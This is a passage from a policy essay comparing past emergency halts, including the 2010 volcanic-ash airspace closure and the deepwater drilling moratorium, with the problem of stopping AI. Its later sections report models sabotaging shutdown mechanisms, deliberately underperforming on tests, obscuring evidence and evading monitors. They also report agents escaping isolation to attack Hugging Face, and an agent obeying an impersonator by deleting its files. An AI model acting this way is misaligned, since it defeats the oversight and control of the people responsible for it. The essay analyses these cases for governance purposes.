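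The advice made sense where aircraft could fly around a cloud. Andrew Haines, the CAA's chief executive, pointed out in CAPA's *Latest statement from CAA Chief Executive* (2010) that there was no room to do so over Europe. Flight Safety Foundation notes that the advice was only a recommendation, so national authorities could have departed from it. But they had no agreed limit on how much ash an engine could safely take in. The British government had dropped volcanic eruptions from its assessment of major risks in 2009, according to The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs*.

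At the peak, airlines cancelled almost 80% of flights, and the closure affected about ten million passengers. *Comparing Two Independent Satellite-Based Algorithms for Detecting and Tracking Ash Clouds* cites airline losses of $250 million a day from 15 to 20 April, or $1.5 billion in all. Airport Technology cites an estimate of $2.2 billion from the consultancy Oxford Economics.

On 16 April the CAA began conference calls with almost 100 organisations about whether aircraft could fly through thin ash. According to the CAA, airliners without passengers flew behind an aircraft carrying measuring instruments over the weekend, and engineers examined the airliners' engines before and after each flight. The engine manufacturers asked for more data on 18 April and still disagreed among themselves the next day. On 20 April, CAPA's *CAA update on volcanic ash situation* (2010) still gave the manufacturers'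 guidance as no exposure to ash at all. At 5:30 that afternoon, the CAA's board met and accepted a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air. Nine engine manufacturers publicly supported the limit, and British airspace reopened at 10 p.m.

A British minister later told Parliament that the new guidance reflected tolerance levels set by the manufacturers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Volcanic Ash (Impact on Aviation) Debate* (2010). But London School of Economics researchers, who interviewed officials and read internal CAA documents, found that mounting costs and stranded holidaymakers had forced regulators to rethink the balance between safety and cost, Breaking Travel News reported. The zero-ash advice had seemed too cautious for years, but it had survived partly because engine manufacturers had a financial interest in making their engines last.

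Lost money therefore explains the timing better than new evidence does. But the regulators did not simply give in, because they waited for the manufacturers' support and enforced the new limit. When ash levels exceeded it from 3 to 5 May, airports in Scotland and Northern Ireland closed again.

The test flights were weaker evidence for the new limit than the minister's account might suggest. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, ash over Europe never exceeded about 0.3 milligrams per cubic metre, so flying through it could hardly show that the limit of 2 milligrams was safe. That figure is hard to reconcile with the May closures, unless officials were relying on forecasts. The engine failures of the 1980s were better evidence that the limit was safe, because they happened in ash about 1,000 times as dense.

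On 17 May the CAA announced that aircraft could fly through up to 4 milligrams of ash for limited periods. Business Traveller's *CAA doubles the safe operating threshold of ash acceptable by engines* (2010) reported that the CAA cited a month of test flights, data from earlier eruptions and further analysis by manufacturers. Each airline also had to assess the risk to its own fleet, according to FlightGlobal. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines with an approved safety case could fly in denser ash, and far fewer people noticed the disruption. But that ash affected Britain for only a few days, so the new rules may be only part of the reason.

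### The deepwater drilling suspension

On the day Britain reopened its airspace, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil poured from BP's well for almost three months. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The order applied to 33 rigs drilling in more than 500 feet of water, but not to wells already producing oil. Drillers had to reach a point where they could safely close the well before they stopped.

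Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships for the rigs, sued along with about 40 other companies. The department could suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but it had to show a rational connection between its findings and its decision. Feldman (2010), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, found no such connection and blocked the order on 22 June. The department's safety report contained no analysis of the danger from the 33 other rigs, most of which had passed inspections since the explosion, and no mention of a depth of 500 feet. There was also no sign that Salazar had considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new rules.

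The department had also damaged its credibility. Its report said seven engineering experts had peer-reviewed the recommendations, but five of them had never agreed to a blanket six-month halt. The draft they had seen would have stopped only exploratory wells in more than 1,000 feet of water. An inspector general found that White House officials had inappropriately changed the report after the review, according to Southwick (2013), in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*.

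Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, also compared the rigs to airplanes, but to defend the halt. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, he said that if a 747 failed and crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew why. His comparison is imperfect because 747s share a design, whereas the 33 rigs belonged to many companies and were not all alike.

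The rigs did have similar emergency equipment. Shear rams are supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal a well that is out of control, but in one study Feldman cites, they failed on three of the six rigs tested. The department also had a reason to stop even a sound rig, because all the ships and equipment for dealing with a spill were already in use on BP's. This was probably its best argument, and Feldman gave it little attention.

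Feldman's ruling did not restart drilling. The department said at once that it would issue another order, and one industry executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. On 12 July Salazar replaced the first suspension with one of the same scope, with fuller reasons and more evidence. In September the appeals court dismissed the government's appeal because the first order no longer had any effect, and no appeals court ever decided whether the suspension was lawful. Judge Dennis, dissenting in the Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), accused his colleagues of shirking their responsibility.

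Salazar lifted the deepwater drilling moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early. His July order had allowed an early end if drilling safety, blowout containment and spill response improved enough. Before drilling, each company now had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it had complied with the rules, according to the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Salazar* (2010). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called the decision premature in *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) because nobody yet knew what had caused the disaster.

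Companies still could not drill without a permit. The regulator's director had promised the first permits by the end of the year, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *First deep-water oil drilling permit since Gulf oil spill plays it safe*. His agency, BOEMRE (2011), announced the first on 28 February 2011, for Noble Energy, which had arranged access to a device for capping its well. IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue* records that some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium".

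The federal report *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (September 2010) estimated that drillers would spend $1.8 billion less over six months and that the Gulf Coast would temporarily have up to 8,000 to 12,000 fewer jobs. The government had earlier estimated 23,000 lost jobs, assuming that companies would dismiss their crews, but many kept most of their workers, and almost all the rigs were still in the Gulf that September. Even the newer figures may be too high, because some companies would have slowed down after the disaster anyway, or too low, because the first permit took nine months instead of six.

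Most of the lost oil production came after the halt. The federal report forecast that output would fall by 31,000 barrels a day in the last quarter of 2010 and by 82,000 in 2011, when the delayed wells would have been producing. Few new deepwater fields started up between 2011 and 2013, according to EIA's *Oil production in federal Gulf of Mexico expected to continue increasing* (2015), but activity revived in 2014. The stricter rules probably account for some of that delay.

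### The halts compared

The costs below measure different things, from fuel bills to lost profits, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Halt | Length | Direct cost | Who bore it | Substitute | Restart condition | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airspace, 2001 | About 2 days | Roughly $600 million | Airlines, then taxpayers | Trains, buses and cars | New airport security measures | Transportation secretary, after talks with the White House and others |
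| European airspace, 2010 | 5½ days in Britain | $1.5 to $2.2 billion | Airlines | None for most long flights | Ash below a set limit | National regulators |
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 4½ months; 9 to the first permit | $1.8 billion in lost spending | Drilling suppliers and workers | Existing wells | New safety rules and blowout containment | Interior secretary |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 20 months in the US | Over $20 billion | Boeing and airlines | Other aircraft | Redesign and pilot training | Each country's regulator |
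| Japan's reactors | Almost 2 years with none running; most never restarted | About $36 billion in fuel in fiscal 2013 | Power companies and customers | Imported fuel and energy saving | Safety standards and local consent | Regulator, local politicians and courts |
| Tylenol capsules, 1982 | About 5 weeks to the new package | $100 million | Johnson & Johnson | Tablets and other painkillers | Sealed packaging | Johnson & Johnson |
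| Galaxy Note 7, 2016 | Permanent; refurbished model after 9 months | $5.3 billion | Samsung | Other phones | Different batteries | Samsung |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About 4 weeks | No estimate | OpenAI and its users | Access through other countries | Age check and privacy changes | Data protection authority |
| Cruise taxis, 2023 | Driverless service never resumed | No separate estimate | General Motors | Other taxis | Regulators' approval | California, then General Motors |
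| Fable 5, 2026 | 18 days | No estimate | Anthropic and its users | Older models | New filter; other terms unpublished | US Commerce Department |

### Cost and duration

Governments are quicker to end the most expensive halts, so the longer halts in these cases cost less per day. The two airspace closures each cost airlines roughly $300 million a day, while the 20-month MAX grounding cost Boeing about $32 million a day and the drilling suspension cut spending by about $10 million a day. No government would have kept all of Europe's airliners on the ground for as long as the MAX. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a halt's daily cost falls as it continues. That cost might be expected to rise, as cash runs out and customers leave for good.

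A fairer test is whether the same halt becomes more expensive as it continues. Some costs jump when a reserve runs out. Boeing built and parked MAXs for nine months before it suspended production, and drilling companies could keep idle crews for six months but not for years. Other costs fall when people adapt, as hospitals did during ransomware attacks. Costs therefore seem likely to accelerate for owners with fixed expenses and limited cash, but less so for users who can do the work another way.

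### Substitutes

A good substitute makes a long halt possible. Japan could burn imported fuel and airlines could fly other jets, but Europe had no replacement for most long flights, and its airspace closure lasted less than a week.

A halt can still be short when users have substitutes. Fable 5's users had other models, and the halt lasted 18 days. Substitutes reduce the pressure from users to restart, but they can increase the pressure from the owner. Johnson & Johnson had a reason to hurry because customers could buy rival painkillers.

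The drilling suspension is an example of pressure from owners and workers. Existing wells kept producing and the federal report forecast no discernible effect on the price of oil, so motorists had little reason to complain, but drilling companies and Louisiana's politicians objected strongly. Senator Mary Landrieu told the commission investigating the spill that the suspension had created a second economic disaster, which could become greater than the first.

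### Restart conditions under pressure

Regulators can abandon a restart condition even if they set it before the halt, which seems a sensible time to set one because nobody is yet losing money. The clearest example of a condition set in advance is the zero-ash advice, which regulators dropped in less than six days. Airlines could not remove the ash, so regulators had to choose between an indefinite closure and a new rule. The FAA, by contrast, worked out its conditions for the MAX during the grounding and held to them while Boeing lost billions. Boeing could meet those conditions by its own efforts, and the FAA could check the result.

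From 20 April 2010, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had an ash limit under which airlines could operate. It kept that limit in early May, when ash closed airports again, but doubled it two weeks later. The CAA had more data by then, so it is hard to say whether it raised the limit because of the evidence or because of pressure to keep flights running.

A vague condition for ending a halt can be the hardest kind to meet. Japan never defined whose consent a reactor needed, so a power company could not prove that it had enough. But vagueness can also help an official who wants to end a halt. Salazar only had to decide that there was an "acceptable margin of safety", and he did so before investigators had finished.

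In these cases, a restart condition seems to withstand pressure to resume when the operator can meet it and someone else checks that it has. The cases do not show that setting the condition early makes much difference. Perez found that AI laws mostly lack restart conditions, so officials using those laws would probably have to set one during the halt.

### Four grounds for restarting

Regulators let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again after Boeing showed that it had fixed the plane's faults. Such proof gives passengers the best reason to trust a restart, provided that investigators found the right faults, but producing it can take years.

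Europe's airliners resumed flying while the volcano was still erupting, after regulators decided that engines could tolerate some ash and changed the safety standard. Such a change can correct an overcautious rule, but it can also disguise the fact that regulators gave in to commercial pressure. Outsiders can tell which happened only if they can examine the evidence for the new standard.

The decision to bring back Mythos 5 was political, since the Commerce Department approved its users without publishing any test the model had passed. The decision to bring back Fable 5 was only partly political, because Anthropic had also added a filter.

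In 2012, the Japanese government let the two Ohi reactors restart because it expected a power shortage that summer, even though its new regulator and compulsory standards were not yet in place. A shortage makes a technology more valuable without making it safer, yet the new regulator did not review the reactors until a year later.

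## How AI differs from a grounded fleet

Barnett and Scher, who want governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide, write that there are "no perfect historical analogies" for such a halt. Comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful to businesses and armies until it has to stop. Inspectors may also have to watch AI more closely, because the same data centres can do both dangerous and harmless work. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as related examples.

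Groundings and reactor shutdowns answer part of this objection, because governments stopped airliners and power stations that people badly wanted to use. But those airliners and power stations didn't give any country a military advantage over its rivals, and AI differs from them in several other ways that could make a halt fail.

### Finding every copy

When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, the whole fleet was 387 aircraft, each with a known owner. A single AI model may be built into thousands of products, and its developer may not know all of them.

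The software engineer Steve Newman wrote Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* shortly after OpenAI's board briefly dismissed its chief executive in November 2023. He imagines an engineer discovering that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. OpenAI would have had to switch off ChatGPT and several separate services for software developers, in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own GPT-4 services, and both companies probably had experimental copies that nobody had listed. Newman also recalls Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in 2016 after users manipulated it into posting offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing.

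The withdrawal of Fable 5 suggests that this obstacle is smaller for hosted models than Newman feared. Anthropic did not need a list of products that used the model, because they all depended on access it could cut off. Users lost the model within five hours. A list would have been more useful for working out who the withdrawal would harm. Copies inside a company are harder to account for. Cutting off customers does not stop internal experiments, such as the one in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

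### Copies that nobody can recall

If a model's weights are public, its developer cannot withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out how developers could restrict a dangerous model after release, but excludes open-weight models because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

How much anyone else could do depends on where the copies are running. Barnett and colleagues think shutting down an AI system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward technically. If it has spread widely to personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could stop it. They suggest investigating measures such as shutting down parts of the electricity grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would probably do more harm than the AI in most emergencies.

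The effort to contain the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008, gives some idea of the work involved in stopping software that has spread widely. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register domain names worked together to contain it. Perez cites a participant who said the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have quit. The owners of the infected computers presumably wanted to get rid of Conficker, but people who download an AI model have chosen to have it. Some would keep it despite a warning, as some owners kept their Galaxy Note 7s.

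The main reply is that a model's weights cannot run without chips. Advanced AI chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and large numbers of them are hard to hide. Scribner reports that in 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that would stop working unless somebody renewed their authorisation. Japan's reactors went offline in a similar way, as inspections fell due and operators could not get clearance to restart.

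Such chips are some way off. The think tank says versions of the technology exist but need hardening against attack, while Barnett and colleagues judged in 2025 that hardware controls on AI use had no working prototypes. Countries would also have to agree to build the controls into every cutting-edge chip. Because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, the controls would be better at preventing new models than at stopping copies of existing ones.

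The last good opportunity to halt an open-weight model is before its release. The FAA could ground the MAX two years after approving it, but a developer that discovers a danger two years after publishing its weights can do little more than warn people.

### Machines that resist

A grounded airliner stays parked, but an AI agent might try to keep working. Perez regards this as a new problem for the law, which has long dealt with people who resist officials but has been able to assume that machines do not. Volkswagen's managers and engineers, for example, were behind the scheme to cheat on emissions tests of its diesel cars.

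In theory, a capable AI system has a reason to avoid shutdown because it can pursue almost any goal better if it is still running. In more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, even when their instructions explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, the standing orders that rank above a user's messages. The trials used artificial dilemmas, and models often suspect that they are being tested, so the results show that resistance is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

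The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, not in a staged dilemma of this kind. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000. They reached the open internet, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Outside investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the software that scored them. The agents also got into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

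Perez treats the incident as proof that AI systems can defeat their controls outside the laboratory. The incident does show this for controls meant to confine an agent, but it is weaker evidence that agents can resist shutdown. Perez describes an escape, and Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with its own defences, which did not depend on the agents' cooperation. Cancelling an agent's passwords or disconnecting the computer it runs on does not depend on its cooperation either.

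Noticing the problem in time may be harder. Under a procedure OpenAI adopted after the breach, an AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. According to Scribner, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight of the 40 were caught every time.

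Agents can also obey too readily. In one case Perez describes, a stranger changed his display name to that of an agent's owner and gave the agent instructions. It shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights. A shutdown system therefore has to check who is giving the order, or attackers could use it.

### Rivals who gain from a halt

Regulators grounded the MAX one after another, and each order made it harder for the rest to keep the plane flying. With AI, a halt in one place may give others a reason to continue. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that withdrew a model as a precaution could fall behind competitors that cared less about safety.

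The Fable 5 suspension gave some support to this argument. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, described it as an opening for Chinese companies seeking more customers abroad. Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that the security specialists who protested against the order also complained that the Chinese company Zhipu was filling the gap. Allied governments did not issue a wave of similar orders. Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* that allied leaders instead worried that American rules could cut off their own projects.

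The suspension lasted only 18 days, though, so the opening it gave rivals did not necessarily lead to a lasting loss. Other governments also had much less reason to follow than in 2019, when MAX crashes had killed 346 people. Nobody had shown that the Fable 5 jailbreak had hurt anyone. If a model had caused a disaster on that scale, customers and regulators might also have questioned the safety of competing models.

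Aviation involved rivalry too. China and the European Union could ground the MAX without hurting a manufacturer of their own, and the regulator in Boeing's home country was the last major one to act. Governments may be just as slow to halt their own AI companies, especially if they think a foreign rival is close behind.

The companies have at least said they want to coordinate. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 calling for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei proposed coordinated checkpoints as AI became more capable. According to Perez, Amodei's counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed the idea that day. But endorsing a proposal is easy, and a company that slows down needs a way to check that the others have too.

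Barnett and Scher suggest that if the United States were far enough ahead in AI, it could stop its own companies first and use the time to negotiate. A halt that required a real sacrifice would also show other countries that the United States took the danger seriously. They don't expect a halt in one country to last, and if the American lead were small, China would probably have to stop at the same time.

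Barnett and colleagues also propose a moratorium on making new AI chips. A few dozen highly advanced factories produce them, and rival countries could easily check whether those factories were operating. They could therefore trust a moratorium more than a promise about software. But existing chips would keep working, so the moratorium would slow the development of stronger models without stopping the use of current ones.

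### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Everyone knew that two MAXs had crashed, but the danger of an AI model may be known only to its developer, which has a financial interest in keeping the model running. Perez points out that although an airline does not build its aircraft, it has its own engineers and flight data, which it can use to challenge the manufacturer. A bank or hospital that uses an AI model cannot inspect it in the same way.

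The AI may also distort the evidence. Researchers have shown that models can deliberately do badly in tests of dangerous abilities. A more capable system might avoid any misbehaviour that people were likely to catch, so a fall in reported incidents would not necessarily mean that the danger had fallen. In its safety policy, Anthropic anticipates AI systems that do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to obscure evidence. It responds by asking for very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer to a system that can obscure evidence.

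Even the Hugging Face attack, which had an outside victim, did not lead to a full independent account. OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A security tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity earlier, on 27 June.

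AI differs less from aviation than it may seem, because the cause of a plane crash can also be hidden. Boeing had a simulator result that would have made the MAX look much more dangerous, and investigators found no evidence that Boeing had shared it with the FAA. Regulators grounded the aircraft anyway, because two similar crashes were alarming enough without an explanation. An AI incident with obvious victims might also prompt a halt. The decision is harder when a model has not yet hurt anyone and officials have only test results, which experts interpret differently.

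Giving independent evaluators access to AI companies would help. Amodei has proposed that they work inside the companies, with the same access as employees and a right to publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Perez wants the law to guarantee such access, since a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when the evidence becomes embarrassing.

### What a halt leaves behind

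Stopping an AI agent does not cancel the payments it has made, recall its messages or restore the records it has changed. Other computers may still carry out some of the instructions it sent before it was stopped.

Perez draws a lesson from a 2013 railway accident in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. An engineer parked an oil train on a slope for the night, relying partly on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with stricter rules for leaving trains parked. Halting an AI agent could likewise cause harm if whoever stops it doesn't deal with its unfinished tasks.

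Halting an AI agent does not undo its earlier actions, just as grounding the MAX did not undo the crashes. A halt is meant to prevent further harm, so those actions count against it only if they go on causing harm. Designers can limit that continuing harm by delaying the most serious actions. Perez suggests holding some transfers before they become final, keeping deleted files recoverable, and storing copies of essential records where no agent can reach them.

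Withdrawing an AI service also leaves the developer free to work on the next model, and could even free up chips for research. Boeing kept building MAXs until January 2020, well into the grounding, but each of those aircraft needed the same correction before it could fly. A new AI model, by contrast, may be more dangerous than the one it replaces.

Barnett and colleagues therefore treat restricting training, post-training and the use of finished models as separate tasks. Limits on large training runs may not be enough, because researchers also find ways to get better results from the same chips. Stopping that work could require banning some lines of research and tracking the people who do it, which would be much more intrusive than grounding an aircraft.

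### No single substitute

When an airliner is grounded or a reactor is idle, a substitute has to do only one kind of work. A general AI model may write software, answer customers and summarise medical records on the same day, and each job needs a different substitute. Perez argues that escalators, refineries and railways were governable because each, unlike AI, was a particular technology confined to one area of life.

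The CrowdStrike failure showed how one faulty update can affect airlines, banks and hospitals at the same time. Hospitals could write notes by hand, but that workaround did not help airlines. Before a planned halt of all AI services, officials would need to know which uses were essential and what could replace AI in each. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to provide a minimum service without AI, such as treating the most urgent patients or authorising payments.

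The objection is much weaker if only one model has to stop, because another general model can take over many of its uses at once. No single machine could have replaced everything that CrowdStrike's customers lost.

### Ways in which AI is easier to stop

When a developer halts an AI model, an older model is often a better substitute than any a grounded airline can find for its planes. Anthropic already uses Opus 4.8 to answer the requests that Fable 5's filter blocks. Airbus similarly returned most of its A320s to the previous version of their software, but technicians had to visit each aircraft, whereas an AI developer can make the change on its own servers. The older model has also been in use longer, so people know more about its faults, although it may share the fault that led to the halt.

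A developer can halt a hosted model without retrieving it from users, because they only connect to it. Samsung had to recover its dangerous phones from customers, which took months, and it never got all of them back. The developer can also keep the model's weights during the halt, so nothing needs to be rebuilt if the model proves safe. A chatbot can stop in the middle of a sentence without hurting anyone, while an airliner has to land first. Stopping agents that control machinery or move money requires more care.

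Only a few companies serve the strongest models, so an official who wanted to withdraw all of them would have fewer organisations to contact than the 59 airlines that flew the MAX. The AI companies also know how to reach their customers, as Samsung did in the Note 7 recall, and this was one of the main reasons that recall worked so well.

Developers can stop part of a model's activity, too. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of restriction, from mild to severe:

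- blocking particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering answers
- forbidding high-risk uses
- shutting the model down

In one of their invented examples, a company raises its hourly limit on customer requests, and political groups use the extra capacity to run agents that destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. This lets it curb the misuse without cutting off a hospital. Having a milder option should also make managers more willing to act on early evidence, when they would hesitate to order a complete shutdown.

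These advantages depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. If the developer publishes them, or a thief copies them, it can no longer block users or limit their requests.

### The three meanings of halting AI

The differences matter to varying degrees for withdrawing a single model, stopping all AI services and stopping the development of stronger models.

| Difference | Withdrawing one model | Stopping all AI services | Stopping development |
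|---|---|---|---|
| Finding every copy | Easy for customers' access, harder inside companies | Officials must reach every provider | Large training runs are easier to find than small research projects |
| Downloaded weights | Prevent a full withdrawal if the model is open | Private copies keep running | More people can build on existing models |
| Resistance | Matters most for agents that can reach other computers | The same danger across many systems at once | Can arise during training and testing |
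| Rivalry | Competitors may gain customers | Countries that stop lose services that others keep | Competitors may take the lead |
| Hidden evidence | People dispute tests of one model | Officials need evidence of a danger common to many models | Officials must judge models that do not exist yet |
| What remains | Past actions, and research on a successor | Past actions, and chips free for research | Existing models stay in use |
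| Substitutes | Older and rival models | None that covers every use | Existing models, at first |

A halt to development would disrupt users least, since they would keep everything they already had. But it would be the hardest kind of halt to justify with evidence like the crashes that led regulators to ground the Boeing 737 MAX, because models that haven't been built have caused no accidents.

### Building an off switch in advance

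Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch" in advance. It could have several levels, and they ask whether a first version might work only within the United States. A full halt might last for decades.

They compare this with three other paths: a race by the US government to dominate AI, light regulation of private companies, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They think all three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That judgement depends heavily on their view that AI much smarter than people would, by default, escape human control and probably cause human extinction. Someone who doubts this could still want an off switch for use against terrorism or a large cyberattack.

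Barnett and Scher accept that false alarms from the switch could do harm and that a government might abuse it. They hope that shared control under a treaty would reduce that risk. They also say that a halt is not a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to develop AI afterwards.

Barnett and colleagues' best argument is that governments must build the means of halting AI before they need them. Officials could improvise the closure of American airspace in 2001 because they already had radar, radios and controllers who knew how to direct aircraft. Nothing comparable exists for AI, and Barnett and colleagues add that chips will become harder to track the longer governments wait.

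Perez also wants preparation, but he sees stopping AI mainly as an institutional problem. A chip that needs permission to run is of little use until somebody has decided who gives permission and on what evidence. He proposes an emergency power over computing infrastructure that would let officials stop a specified activity when serious harm was imminent. Officials would give reasons for each order and state the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short time unless they showed that it was still necessary. Because some stops will fail, he also wants society to prepare for the damage. He leaves aside how far one country's orders should reach into another, a question central to the kind of halt Barnett and Scher have in mind.

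### Whether anyone would press the button

Newman doubts that people would use an off switch in time even if it worked. The person in charge of it would probably belong to the organisation that built the AI. A shutdown would hurt shareholders, employees and customers, who would know exactly what they had lost, while everyone would benefit from a smaller chance of some unknown disaster. If the halt succeeded, nobody could be sure that it had been necessary. Newman writes that if NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to prove that cold weather was dangerous.

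People can also find a good reason to wait a little longer. NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached in 2022, because moving it indoors would have delayed the mission. Managers kept hoping for a better forecast until it was too late to move it.

Newman's main example is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023. The board had the power to remove him, but he was soon back. His departure threatened a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion, and senior employees had been expecting multi-million-dollar payouts from it. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that the board lost support because it never gave a convincing reason. If so, a halt may need a clear public explanation, like the one the two crashes provided for grounding the MAX.

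The alert of 27 June 2026 is a more direct test. Axios reports that OpenAI's on-call staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. Stopping it would have cost far less than withdrawing a product, and no customers would have lost anything. The staff may simply have misjudged the danger, so their decision does not prove that money or careers influenced them. But it does support Newman's prediction that people will hesitate, even when the stakes for the company are low.

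People sometimes stop things quickly. Air traffic managers cleared the airspace in 2001 without waiting for permission, and OpenAI paused its own training in September 2026 after another model escaped. But both acted just after seeing something go badly wrong, and Newman worries mostly about the period before that happens.

He would have an independent body, probably part of the government, decide when to shut down an AI, just as a range safety officer decides when to destroy a failing rocket. The body would need clear criteria and regular rehearsals. Developers would warn customers that any advanced AI might be shut down, so that customers did not use it for critical systems, and the economy would avoid relying on a single model. Even then, he considers shutdown an "extremely questionable safety plan". OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses part of his concern, because staff who are unsure now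 have to pause the activity, but the people making that decision still work for OpenAI.
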